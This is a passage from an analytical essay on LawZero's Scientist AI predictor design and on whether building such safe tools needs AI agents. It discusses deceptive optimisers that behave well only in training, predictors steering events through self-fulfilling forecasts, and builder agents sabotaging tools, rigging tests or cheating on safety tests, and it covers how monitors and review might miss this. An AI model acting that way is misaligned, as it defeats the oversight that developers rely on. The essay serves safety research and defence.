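where Dₙ is the dataset of n records. The prior, P₀, gives a starting probability to every causal account of the world that the system can express, with higher probabilities for shorter accounts. The records then raise the probability of the accounts that explain them well and lower the probability of the others. The result, Pₙ, is called the Bayesian posterior. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a problem of this size, so the network learns to approximate it.

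The dataset records that the claim about lorries was made, not that it is true. Whenever a record reports a claim, a second model, the Explainer, must propose that the claim is true as one possible cause of the record, and Q must assign a probability to that explanation. Suppose Q initially assigns a 90% probability to the bridge being strong enough. It also assigns the toll company a 95% chance of making its statement if the bridge is strong enough and a 60% chance if it isn't, because the company wants the tolls. The statement raises the odds from 9 to 9 × 0.95/0.6 = 14.25, or 93%. If a sensor then records a sag that occurs on 2% of strong bridges and 40% of weak ones, the odds fall to 14.25 × 0.02/0.4 = 0.71, or 42%.

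If a hundred newspapers copied the press release, the probability that it is true would hardly change, because they would have copied it either way. But a model that imitates text would have a hundred more examples to follow.

Q can answer immediately or, more slowly, with the Explainer's help. In the second case, the Explainer suggests several sets of intermediate statements, such as "The sensor was faulty", Q estimates how likely each statement is, and the program averages the results. People can read these statements alongside the answer. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior "honest" because it depends only on the prior and the data, not on what an answer will cause. It can still be wrong if the data are poor.

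The third stage is deployment behind a guardrail. The designers name a harmful event H, such as a deadly collapse. Before the program releases an answer, it asks Q how likely H is if it releases the answer and if it withholds it, and calculates

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold), where logit p = ln[p / (1 − p)].

If the difference reaches a threshold α, the program gives no prediction. Suppose someone asks whether removing four particular bolts would bring the bridge down, and Q estimates that answering would raise the chance of a deadly collapse from 0.1% to 0.2%. The difference is about 0.69, so with α set at 0.5 the program gives no answer.

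A haulier who asks whether the bridge can carry the company's lorries gets the answer, a 42% probability, because that answer will probably keep the lorries off the bridge. Without it, the haulier might have only the press release to go on. The guardrail's rule is based on the assumption that silence is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues accept that cases where silence carries its own risk need a separate analysis.

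The same guardrail can check what another AI system proposes to do. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent wants to install a software patch, and the predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. In both uses, Q supplies the estimate of harm. A predictor that underestimated the harm of its own dangerous answers would therefore let them through, and the safety argument is mainly about how likely training is to produce such a predictor.

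### What training may not reward

Bengio and colleagues' version of consequence-invariant training excludes any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of the actual, predicted or merely desired effects of deploying its answers. The rule forbids developers to:

- use reinforcement learning to bring about preferred future events, including users' approval
- choose between checkpoints (versions of the network saved at different points in training) by their results after deployment
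- feed the results of released predictions back into the same training run
- let a training signal pass back through a released prediction when the system simulates its effects
- train the part that chooses web searches or other tools to achieve anything beyond better predictions

The ban on choosing checkpoints by their accuracy after release guards against accidentally selecting for influence over people. Suppose a company releases 50 checkpoints of a traffic forecaster, each in a different city, and keeps the one with the smallest error after a month. Drivers read the forecasts and change their plans, so a checkpoint whose forecasts happened to push drivers into a regular pattern could beat one that modelled traffic better. The company's choice would then have the same effect as a reward for influencing drivers, even though nobody wrote one. The company could safely compare the checkpoints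 on recorded journeys instead.

The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, because the rule restricts what training selects for but not what the predictor can be asked. Developers may also add data about what happened after deployment to a larger dataset for a later training run, where it counts as ordinary evidence.

Critics object to that last permission because a predictor could influence its successor's training by changing the world that the next dataset describes. Bengio and colleagues reply that each run trains on a fixed dataset, so a predictor gains nothing in its own training from shaping the next one. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long scheme harder to carry out. This is a good answer about what a predictor learns in a single run, but over several runs much depends on the developers. If a company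 kept only the designs whose answers customers liked, the company itself would be selecting for consequences, like the company that keeps a route planner because it attracts visitors.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Critics of the 2025 proposal objected that if a predictor answers as though nobody will hear it, some of its forecasts will be wrong solely because people act on them.

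The 2026 paper treats the release of a forecast as an event with effects of its own. If Q̃ stands for the released forecast, do(Q̃ = q) means setting that forecast to q and working out what follows. A forecast is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

so that the predictor would still endorse it after taking account of people's reactions.

Sometimes announcing any forecast makes it wrong. Suppose drivers avoid the bridge when the announced chance of a jam is at least 50%, which cuts the real chance to 10%, and otherwise use it as normal, which makes the real chance 80%. Announcing 10% would then make the real chance 80%, and vice versa. The program can instead choose the forecast with the smallest gap between the announced and real chances, which is just under 50% and misses by about 30 points.

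In other cases, several forecasts pass. If savers withdraw their money from a bank when they hear that it will probably fail, the chance of failure might be 90% after a gloomy forecast and 5% after a calm one. Forecasts of 90% and 5% are then equally accurate. Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold choose between them, and it must follow explicit criteria that people have audited, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted chance of harm.

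This is better than leaving the choice to a network that nobody can interpret. But the code that announces 5% still determines what happens to the bank, so the complete system selects an outcome even though the predictor does not. The choice is easy for a solvent bank, but people may disagree about which outcome is safe when the forecast is about an election or a war.

A predictor could also use self-fulfilling forecasts to steer events without losing accuracy. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a numbered line. The predictor forecasts the chance of a step to the right, and any forecast it releases between 25% and 75% becomes the true chance. A predictor with a hidden preference for position 5 could forecast 75% whenever the marker was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above. The marker would then hover around 5, and no measure of accuracy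 would reveal the preference.

The formal definition of consequence-invariance is meant to exclude this behaviour. Let σ be a reshuffling of future events that leaves the past alone and only exchanges futures that the prior treats as equally likely. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such reshuffling. On the numbered line, σ can swap left and right. The forecast of a right step from −3 must then equal the forecast of a left step from 3. The predictor that prefers 5 gives 75% for one and 25% for the other, so it fails. The Bayesian posterior passes, and the proof takes a few lines: the data belong to the past, which σ leaves alone, and σ by definition doesn't change the prior.

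However, a predictor that steered the marker towards 0 would also pass, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point this out, and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the predictor's language can express, which they have not analysed. They also cannot expect a network to have the property at the start of training, when its errors are haphazard, so they require only that the training process treat a predictor and its reshuffled version alike. Outsiders would find this difficult to check, and exactly how the formal requirement relates to the plain ban on rewarding consequences is still an open question.

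### Dangerous predictors along the way

If training reached its target exactly, Q would equal the honest posterior Pₙ, and the system would be safe as long as a guardrail using honest estimates of harm was good enough. Real training passes through a long series of imperfect networks and stops short of the target. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask whether training can pass through dangerous predictors before it reaches the honest one.

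They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, A_safe, compared with never answering at all. The limit applies to the whole period of use, unlike α, which applies to one answer. Their main theorem states that, at any step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The two factors, R_shell and C_bad, are defined by sorting predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that all the predictors in a band are about equally far from the honest posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band before training, when parameters are set at random. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. It does not count moving the network from a high-loss band to a low-loss one, which is the purpose of training.

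The chance of a dangerous predictor at a given step is an average of the dangerous fractions in the bands, weighted by how likely training is to be in each band. None of these fractions can exceed C_bad × R_shell, so the chance of a dangerous predictor can't either.

Suppose, for illustration, that one network in 10⁹ is dangerous in the worst band. If training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 10⁻⁶. If training can multiply it by 10⁹, the bound is 1, and the theorem excludes nothing because every probability is at most 1.

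The bound applies to each step separately. With a million steps and a bound of one in a million for each, the bounds add up to 1, so the theorem does not guarantee that a whole run avoids dangerous predictors. This matters little if the developers decide in advance which step's network to release and keep the others in the laboratory. Those other networks receive only training questions and could do harm only through what people or programs did with their answers, although somebody could still steal one.

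### Two unmeasured factors

Nobody has measured either factor. Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice, but give structural reasons to expect both to be small.

They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 critical messages. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages as safe. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

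They also give a geometric version. Suppose a predictor's errors can point in d independent directions, of which m matter for the harm. If the direction is random, the share of the squared error that falls in the harmful directions averages m/d. For any larger share v, the chance of reaching it is at most

exp{−(d/2) [v ln(v / (m/d)) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v) / (1 − m/d))]}.

With 10,000 directions, of which 100 matter, the average share is 1%. The chance that it reaches 5% is already below 10⁻⁸⁹.

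Both calculations assume that the errors are independent, but a single cause could produce all of them. If a network contained a learned optimiser with the goal of harming users, it could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If one network in a billion in some band had such an optimiser, R_shell would be at least 10⁻⁹, however many errors the plan needed. Bengio and colleagues call their 1% illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also warn that the geometric estimate can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions in which the training loss barely changes.

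Critics also object that selecting for accuracy might itself produce an agent. Bengio and colleagues reply that influencing the world cannot improve a score on fixed data, and that an optimiser which misjudged harm would increase the training loss. They require questions about harm to make up a meaningful share of training so that such errors noticeably affect the loss. This reply is persuasive against a system that misbehaves all the time, but less so against the optimiser Hubinger and colleagues describe, which performs well only during training, so its errors would not show in the training loss.

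To behave that way, a network would need some way to tell training from use. In one study on LawZero's list, researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing language models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while the models read a particular sentence. The models could usually identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The study also compared two kinds of disturbance. Dropout, which switches off parts of a network, is sometimes used in training, while developers sometimes add random noise when a model is in use. Some of the models could learn from examples to tell the two apart, which LawZero describes as a possible signal of "training awareness". The study did not find models using the signal to deceive anyone, and none of the models was a Scientist AI predictor.

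The case for a small C_bad is that nothing in the training signal favours dangerous predictors, so training could concentrate on them only by accident, for instance if they happened to share some feature with accurate ones. Hubinger and colleagues' work on learned optimisers gives a reason to worry about such accidents. They expect varied tasks to favour internal search, and few tasks are as varied as predicting every statement about the world. A network with random parameters is very unlikely to contain a working search process, so if training regularly built one with a bad objective, C_bad would be enormous. Bengio and colleagues' remedy removes the reward for harmful objectives but leaves the pressure towards search in place.

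The paper proposes some tests. Researchers could look for dangerous predictors within a narrow band of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not confirm it. Researchers could also check whether quantities available during training, such as the gradients that determine each update, predict which networks belong to a harmless stand-in for the dangerous group. Measuring R_shell at low loss looks especially hard, because almost no random networks predict well enough to be sampled.

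Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can rely instead on the simpler result that the system becomes safe as training approaches the honest posterior. It requires no assumption about dangerous predictors during training, but it doesn't establish how much computing is enough.

Even then, the guardrail has to work over many answers. Ten answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.45 would all pass a threshold of 0.5. If these increases added together, they would multiply the odds by about 90 and turn a risk of 0.1% into about 8%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the guardrail keeps the total within A_safe when its estimates are honest. The theorem also doesn't establish that the dataset contains enough information to recognise a hazard. It defines danger by the honest posterior's estimates, so neither the guardrail nor the bound would cover a hazard unknown to science.

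*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release about the paper, describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. Nobody yet knows whether a trained predictor would meet those conditions.

### What the predictor knows and what it reports

The design also depends on the predictor treating a plain factual question as a question about the world. Most of its data outside mathematics and the sciences will be reports of what people said, so it might learn to interpret "The bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries" as "People would say that the bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries". It would then be another imitator, predicting what people would say instead of whether the bridge can carry the lorries.

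Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the intended meaning because it explains more. One fact about the bridge can account for the engineer's report, the sensor reading and the complaints of lorry drivers in three languages, whereas a theory about what people say needs a separate explanation for each. They present this as an assumption to test. Researchers could ask the predictor the same question in both forms, or in paraphrase and translation, and look for contradictions. The bridge is a favourable case because a sensor can show whether the claim is true. Nearly all the evidence about somebody's intentions is testimony, so the data would do much less to distinguish the factual meaning from what people say.

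A predictor may also represent information that its answers don't reveal. Getting a model to report this information is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Scientist AI partly addresses it by having the Explainer write its reasoning as statements, to which Q assigns probabilities. A plausible but false line of reasoning should conflict with Q's other estimates and so increase the training loss. But some of what a network represents may not be expressible in sentences. Bengio and colleagues accept that the problem is only partly solved, but argue that safety doesn't require a full solution because hidden knowledge does harm only if it leads to coordinated errors. The safety argument therefore depends again on C_bad and R_shell.

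Another objection is that causes can't be learned from observation alone. Two causal accounts can fit the same records equally well, and an experiment may be the only way to choose between them. The dataset would include the results of past experiments, and the design rules out any account in which an effect comes before its cause. Bengio and colleagues also assume that the data become informative enough as they accumulate. If nobody has done the decisive experiment, an honest predictor can only divide its probability between the rival accounts until someone does. People can run the experiment, or a scaffold can request it under audited rules, so the objection applies more to the method's speed than to its safety.

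The safety argument covers only goals that might arise inside a single predictor. It excludes:

- people who use an honest predictor to do harm
- agents that somebody builds by adding a scaffold
- questions designed to trick the system
- several predictors that interact
- honest mistakes from a lack of data or computing

Leaving out misuse is a serious omission for a system this general. Bengio and colleagues expect a good predictor to keep a language model's ability to predict the next word, because anyone could ask it how likely each continuation of a text is. Someone with a copy that has no guardrail could then use it to imitate agents, as they could with any language model.

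### What LawZero has built

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments with a trained Scientist AI predictor. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed the study of disturbed language models, the non-technical overview and the 2025 paper, but not yet the 2026 paper, so it may omit other work too.

LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic magazine article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first use will be as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's action could cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. Testing such a guardrail without dangerous agents is a separate problem.

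It is less clear how far the system will rely on existing language models. In an interview from LawZero's launch, reported in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said that open-source AI models would be used to train the system. He wanted to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. The 2026 paper describes a predictor that does not start from a pre-trained language model, though it invites experiments with one that does. The two accounts are compatible if LawZero uses existing models for early demonstrations and trains the full predictor from scratch.

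A predictor trained from a language model would start with the habits of imitation that contextualisation is meant to prevent. Further training might hide those habits without removing them, as Lee and colleagues found when they tried to make a bilingual model forget Korean. The bound would also be harder to apply, because R_shell would have to describe networks that start from a trained model, which are much more likely than random ones to contain a working search process.

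Even a predictor trained from scratch needs a program to rewrite its sources as attributed records, because a web-sized collection of text is too large for people to convert by hand. That program will probably be a language model or contain one. It could mistakenly record claims as facts, and Bengio and colleagues leave attacks on it to future work. But existing language models can tell a quotation from a measurement reasonably well, and the job involves no long-term planning or access to the outside world, so it gives developers no reason to build a more dangerous agent than the ones they have.

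The greater difficulty is how capable the predictor must be. Bengio told the same interviewer that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero would therefore have to match the leading agents' understanding without the reinforcement learning that their developers rely on, and it has not yet published a comparison at any scale.

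## Does the engineering need AI agents?

The rules of the Scientist AI design restrict what training may reward, but they don't restrict who does the engineering. A developer could follow every rule and still have an AI agent write the program that trains the predictor, so a dangerous agent could help build a tool that has no goals of its own.

Laboratories now use agents for much of their engineering, but this does not show that they need them. Agents may only save time and money, as a spreadsheet does for an accountant who could do the same sums by hand. Developers could then decide whether the saving is worth the hazard. The stronger forms of the claim are true only if engineering without agents would be too slow to be useful, as calculating a modern weather forecast by hand would be.

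### How much of the work agents do

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure covers production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code.

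Google's best-known figure dates from October 2024, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. That count can include suggestions that finish a line while an engineer types, so it is little evidence of how much code agents wrote.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of work, because someone still has to decide what to build and check that it works. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

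In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which grades research and development tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no person involved). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of the company's AI research and development had reached AL4 by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

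*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic calculated these numbers. Staff drew about 15,000 tasks from July work records and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 types. Claude then investigated how people carried out each type, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. The index therefore depends on Claude's judgement of its own contribution.

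In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also mentions, is an AI researcher by March 2028.

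The companies produced all these figures about themselves, using their own definitions. The figures describe a similar division of labour, in which people set the goals and agents do a growing share of the rest of the work.

Anthropic's own tests help show where agents are strong. In one, a model receives code that trains a small AI system and must make the code run faster without failing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. But an agent-free project could give researchers months instead of hours, so the result doesn't establish that the task needs an agent.

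Claude is less impressive at judging what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which was told how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. But for 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

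### How much faster development has become

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

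The result depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster too.

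Anthropic's assessment changed within three months. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises as two conditions. Progress must be, or be expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from computing power or other inputs.

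In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September it still found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. That month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

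On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based this claim on its general pace of progress and how capable it expected later models to be, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Unlike the September finding, which concerns a speed-up already achieved, the 10 November claim therefore includes a forecast.

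### The cost of giving agents up

A doubled pace is a saving of time, and Amdahl's law gives a way to estimate what a developer would lose without it. Suppose a project takes T months without agents, and agents can do a share p of that work s times faster. With agents, it takes

T × [(1 − p) + p/s].

If a project would take people 12 months without agents, and agents can do half the work five times faster, the people's half still takes 6 months and the agents' half takes 1.2, for a total of 7.2 months. Giving up agents would therefore add 4.8 months. The table shows how this delay changes with the share of the work that agents can do.

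| Share of a 12-month project that agents can do | Length if agents work five times faster | Shortest possible length, however fast the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.0 months | 10.8 months |
| 50% | 7.2 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 3.4 months | 1.2 months |

The share is measured by the time people would have needed to do the work, not by lines of code. In the 7.2-month project, the agents' work takes only a sixth of the calendar time.

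METR's estimates allow a rough calculation for Anthropic. If the company's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. A year's progress at the present pace would then take 12 × 2/1.2 = 20 months without AI. If the 80% is right but the present pace is anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, the answer ranges from about 15 to 26 months.

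This calculation could underestimate or overestimate the loss. AI already gave some help during the earlier period that METR used for comparison, so a company that gave up all AI help would lose more than calculated. But METR's sources inside Anthropic said that AI mainly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, so a company that gave up only its unsupervised agents would lose less.

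Employees' own estimates are much higher. Infobae reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but that METR considered this very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. By Amdahl's law, doing 55% of the work 12 times as fast would only double the overall pace.

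A growing share of the work left to people is supervising AI. In an October study of its own workforce, Anthropic found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Agents save less time than they seem to if people have to spend much of the saved time managing them.

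If better models keep speeding up the research that produces their successors, a developer that doesn't use agents will fall further behind every year, and a growing delay would be harder to accept than a fixed one. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion. Even a growing delay would show only that development without agents is slower. Agents would be necessary only if no team could complete some step in building the tool without them, even with more time.

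### Why a narrow tool may need them less

The frontier labs' figures may be a poor guide to what it would take to build something like AlphaFold 2. METR measured how fast general-purpose models improved on tests with clear answers, at a company whose staff can use models unavailable outside it. Much of such a company's work is writing and running software.

The slowest step in building a scientific tool may be something other than programming, such as collecting data. AlphaFold 2 trained in less than two weeks, on protein structures that biologists had spent decades determining. If collecting measurements and building a model takes a year, and programming is a tenth of that, agents that program five times faster save only about a month. Agents could save more if they also planned and ran the laboratory work, but that would be a much broader job than writing code.

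However, a narrow tool often has a clear measure of performance, which makes the programming easy to automate. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which a language model rewrites a scientific program, a computer runs and scores the new version, and a search procedure chooses which versions to develop further. The system produced 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also found 40 methods for analysing single-cell data that beat the best human-made methods on a public leaderboard.

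This is a documented case of an AI system building narrow scientific models, but such cases don't prove that agents are necessary. People had built the models that the system beat, and those models were already useful. A developer without agents would have had a somewhat worse forecast, and perhaps a better one later.

### Many services and no single agent

Aygün and colleagues' system is much more limited than an agent that runs a whole research programme. Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that similarly limited systems could together do all of AI research. AI research and development consists of tasks such as designing a network, writing code and testing the result, and developers can automate each task with a separate service that has a limited aim. Building AI services is itself one of these tasks, so some services can help to build better ones.

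The technology can then improve itself without any one program rewriting itself. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services, a collection that could eventually do anything a general intelligence can. He regards agents as one kind of product the collection might offer, rather than "a natural or necessary engine of progress". People choose the aims and can monitor the process without approving every step of basic research.

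For the route planner, one service might propose changes to the search method, another might write the code, and a third might time it on stored maps. None of them needs information about the company's owners or access to the internet. Drexler also argues that optimising a system for a limited task is itself a limited task, so the service that improves the planner doesn't need broad goals.

The hard part is joining the services together. When a new version of the planner performs badly, the fault could be in the data, the code or the original idea, and someone must decide which to investigate. If people decide, they may limit how much automation can speed up the work, as Amdahl's law describes. If a program decides, and keeps adjusting its plans until the planner improves, it starts to look like the agent that Drexler hoped to do without. He thinks that even high-level design can be broken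 down into parts that are not agent-like, but he accepts that researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging from a collection of services. He also warns that such services could help people develop dangerous agents.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, is a good test of the proposal. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores any version (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Language models propose changes to the code, and the evaluator runs each new version. The system stores promising versions in a database and draws on them for further proposals.

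One resulting program, a rule for assigning jobs to machines, recovered on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another made a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so AI was improving the process that makes AI, as Drexler expected.

DeepMind calls AlphaEvolve a coding agent, and the complete system does select changes over many steps to raise a score. But people choose the score, and the system only writes programs and runs them in the evaluator. It doesn't need long-term plans about anything else. This supports Drexler's view that developers can automate valuable engineering without putting a general agent in charge.

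But it supports him only for problems that can be scored well automatically. An evaluator can time a calculation in seconds, but no simple program can score how promising a research direction is. A 1% reduction in training time is also far short of automating AI research as a whole.

General coding agents are a harder case for him. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude examined the running jobs, tested one setting at a time and found the obscure debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. Narrow services would have struggled because nobody knew beforehand which one to use.

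Many developers have chosen this kind of agent. In a separate analysis of its coding product, Anthropic reports that coding agents now work on more than twice as large a proportion of GitHub projects as they did in late 2025. Users of its Claude Code agent spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Drexler presented his model partly as a description of how AI development works and partly as a recommendation. The description is now less accurate, although so far he has been right that people would keep making the strategic decisions.

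His recommendation could still be sound. The popularity of general agents shows that they are convenient, but it doesn't show that bounded services would fail. A fairer test would have two teams build the same scientific tool with the same budget, one using a general agent and the other using only bounded services like AlphaEvolve. If the second team finished only a few months after the first, the engineering would not need a general agent.

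The comparison should also account for how hazardous each agent is. A modest coding agent that can edit one folder and has no internet connection may be harmless, and a team building a narrow tool may need nothing stronger. An agent with access to a large cluster and the skill to diagnose unfamiliar systems is more worrying, since an agent that can repair such a system could also damage it. The claim depends on how much developers would lose by giving up the more hazardous kind.

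### If the builder is untrustworthy

A dangerous agent could also cause harm through the tool. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) gives the classic model of this problem, a compiler that someone has secretly altered to recognise two programs.

When the altered compiler processes the program that checks passwords, it adds a hidden way in. When it processes a compiler's source code, it adds both alterations to the new compiler. The attacker can then remove the alterations from the source code, so anyone who reads it will find nothing wrong, but each new compiler built with the altered one will still contain them. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

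An AI agent that engineers a tool is in a similar position to the compiler. If a company asked an agent to build Scientist AI, the agent could introduce a training signal that rewards influence, make the rewriting program record some claims as facts, or make the guardrail overlook one category of harm. The resulting system would differ from the safe design the company had on paper. If the agent also wrote the tests, they might not reveal the difference.

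Using an untrustworthy builder would undermine the mathematical case for Scientist AI, which assumes that nothing in the training signal favours dangerous predictors. The builder could add such a bias, which could lead to a very large C_bad, the factor by which training can multiply the fraction of predictors that are dangerous.

An AI agent could make the tool it builds unsafe without having an elaborate plan to do so. It could cheat on safety tests, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on some programming tests. Anthropic also says that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors. An agent that produces training data as well as code could also pass on its traits through that data.

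### Review and independent rebuilding

Human reviewers can check that the source code matches the design, as far as they understand it. For example, they can check that the loss uses only recorded data and that no reward depends on users' reactions. They cannot tell from the source code whether the compiler translated it faithfully, and they cannot read a trained network's parameters the way they read code.

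Large laboratories are also struggling to review everything their AI systems do. Reading all the output of interactive Claude sessions could take more than half the working week in some Anthropic teams, according to an October study by the company, reported by the Russian site iXBT in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which only about 50 reach a person.

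Automated review helps, but it misses many bugs. Anthropic tested its Claude-based code reviewer on changes that had contributed to past failures of its website, and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs. Those bugs were presumably accidental, and an agent hiding a change would try to make it harder to find. A reviewer from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code might also miss the same flaws. A narrow tool has an advantage because its code may be short enough for several people to read in full.

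Independent rebuilding can address Thompson's problem more directly. David Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) describes how to check a suspect compiler using a second one from a different origin. The second compiler translates the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting program translates the same source code again. If the process is repeatable and nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler, the final result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. A match shows that the machine code corresponds to the source, unless both compilers contain the same hidden alteration. People still have to read the source to learn whether it is harmless.

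Neural networks can rarely be compared this exactly. Small differences in the order of calculations can change the parameters, so two training runs may produce different networks even without tampering. Testers can compare the networks' answers, but they could miss a hidden behaviour that only an unusual question triggers. It is safer to discard the agent's version and use the one rebuilt from reviewed code and data, using software from before coding agents became common.

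This can be practical for a narrow tool. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) reproduced AlphaFold 2 with their own code, trained it from scratch and matched its accuracy. They were not checking for sabotage, but their work shows that a separate team can rebuild a major scientific tool once somebody has published how it works. Rebuilding a leading general-purpose model would cost far more, and few organisations could afford it.

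Developers could also use an agent's ideas without using its code. An agent might discover a better network design, which people would then study, implement and train themselves. They would still have to consider whether the design had a hidden flaw. Rebuilding the tool this way could make it more trustworthy, but the agent could still escape or be stolen while it was working on the design.

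## Does testing a tool require something dangerous?

A team that throws away an agent's code and rebuilds a tool from reviewed source still has to test what the tool can do. Before calling the tool safe, the team has to show that it is accurate, that it lacks dangerous abilities, and that other people can't easily add them.

Testing a tool's accuracy requires only held-out data, meaning records that the developers kept out of training. Such data were enough to test AlphaFold 2 and FGN, and nobody had to make either model more capable to test it.

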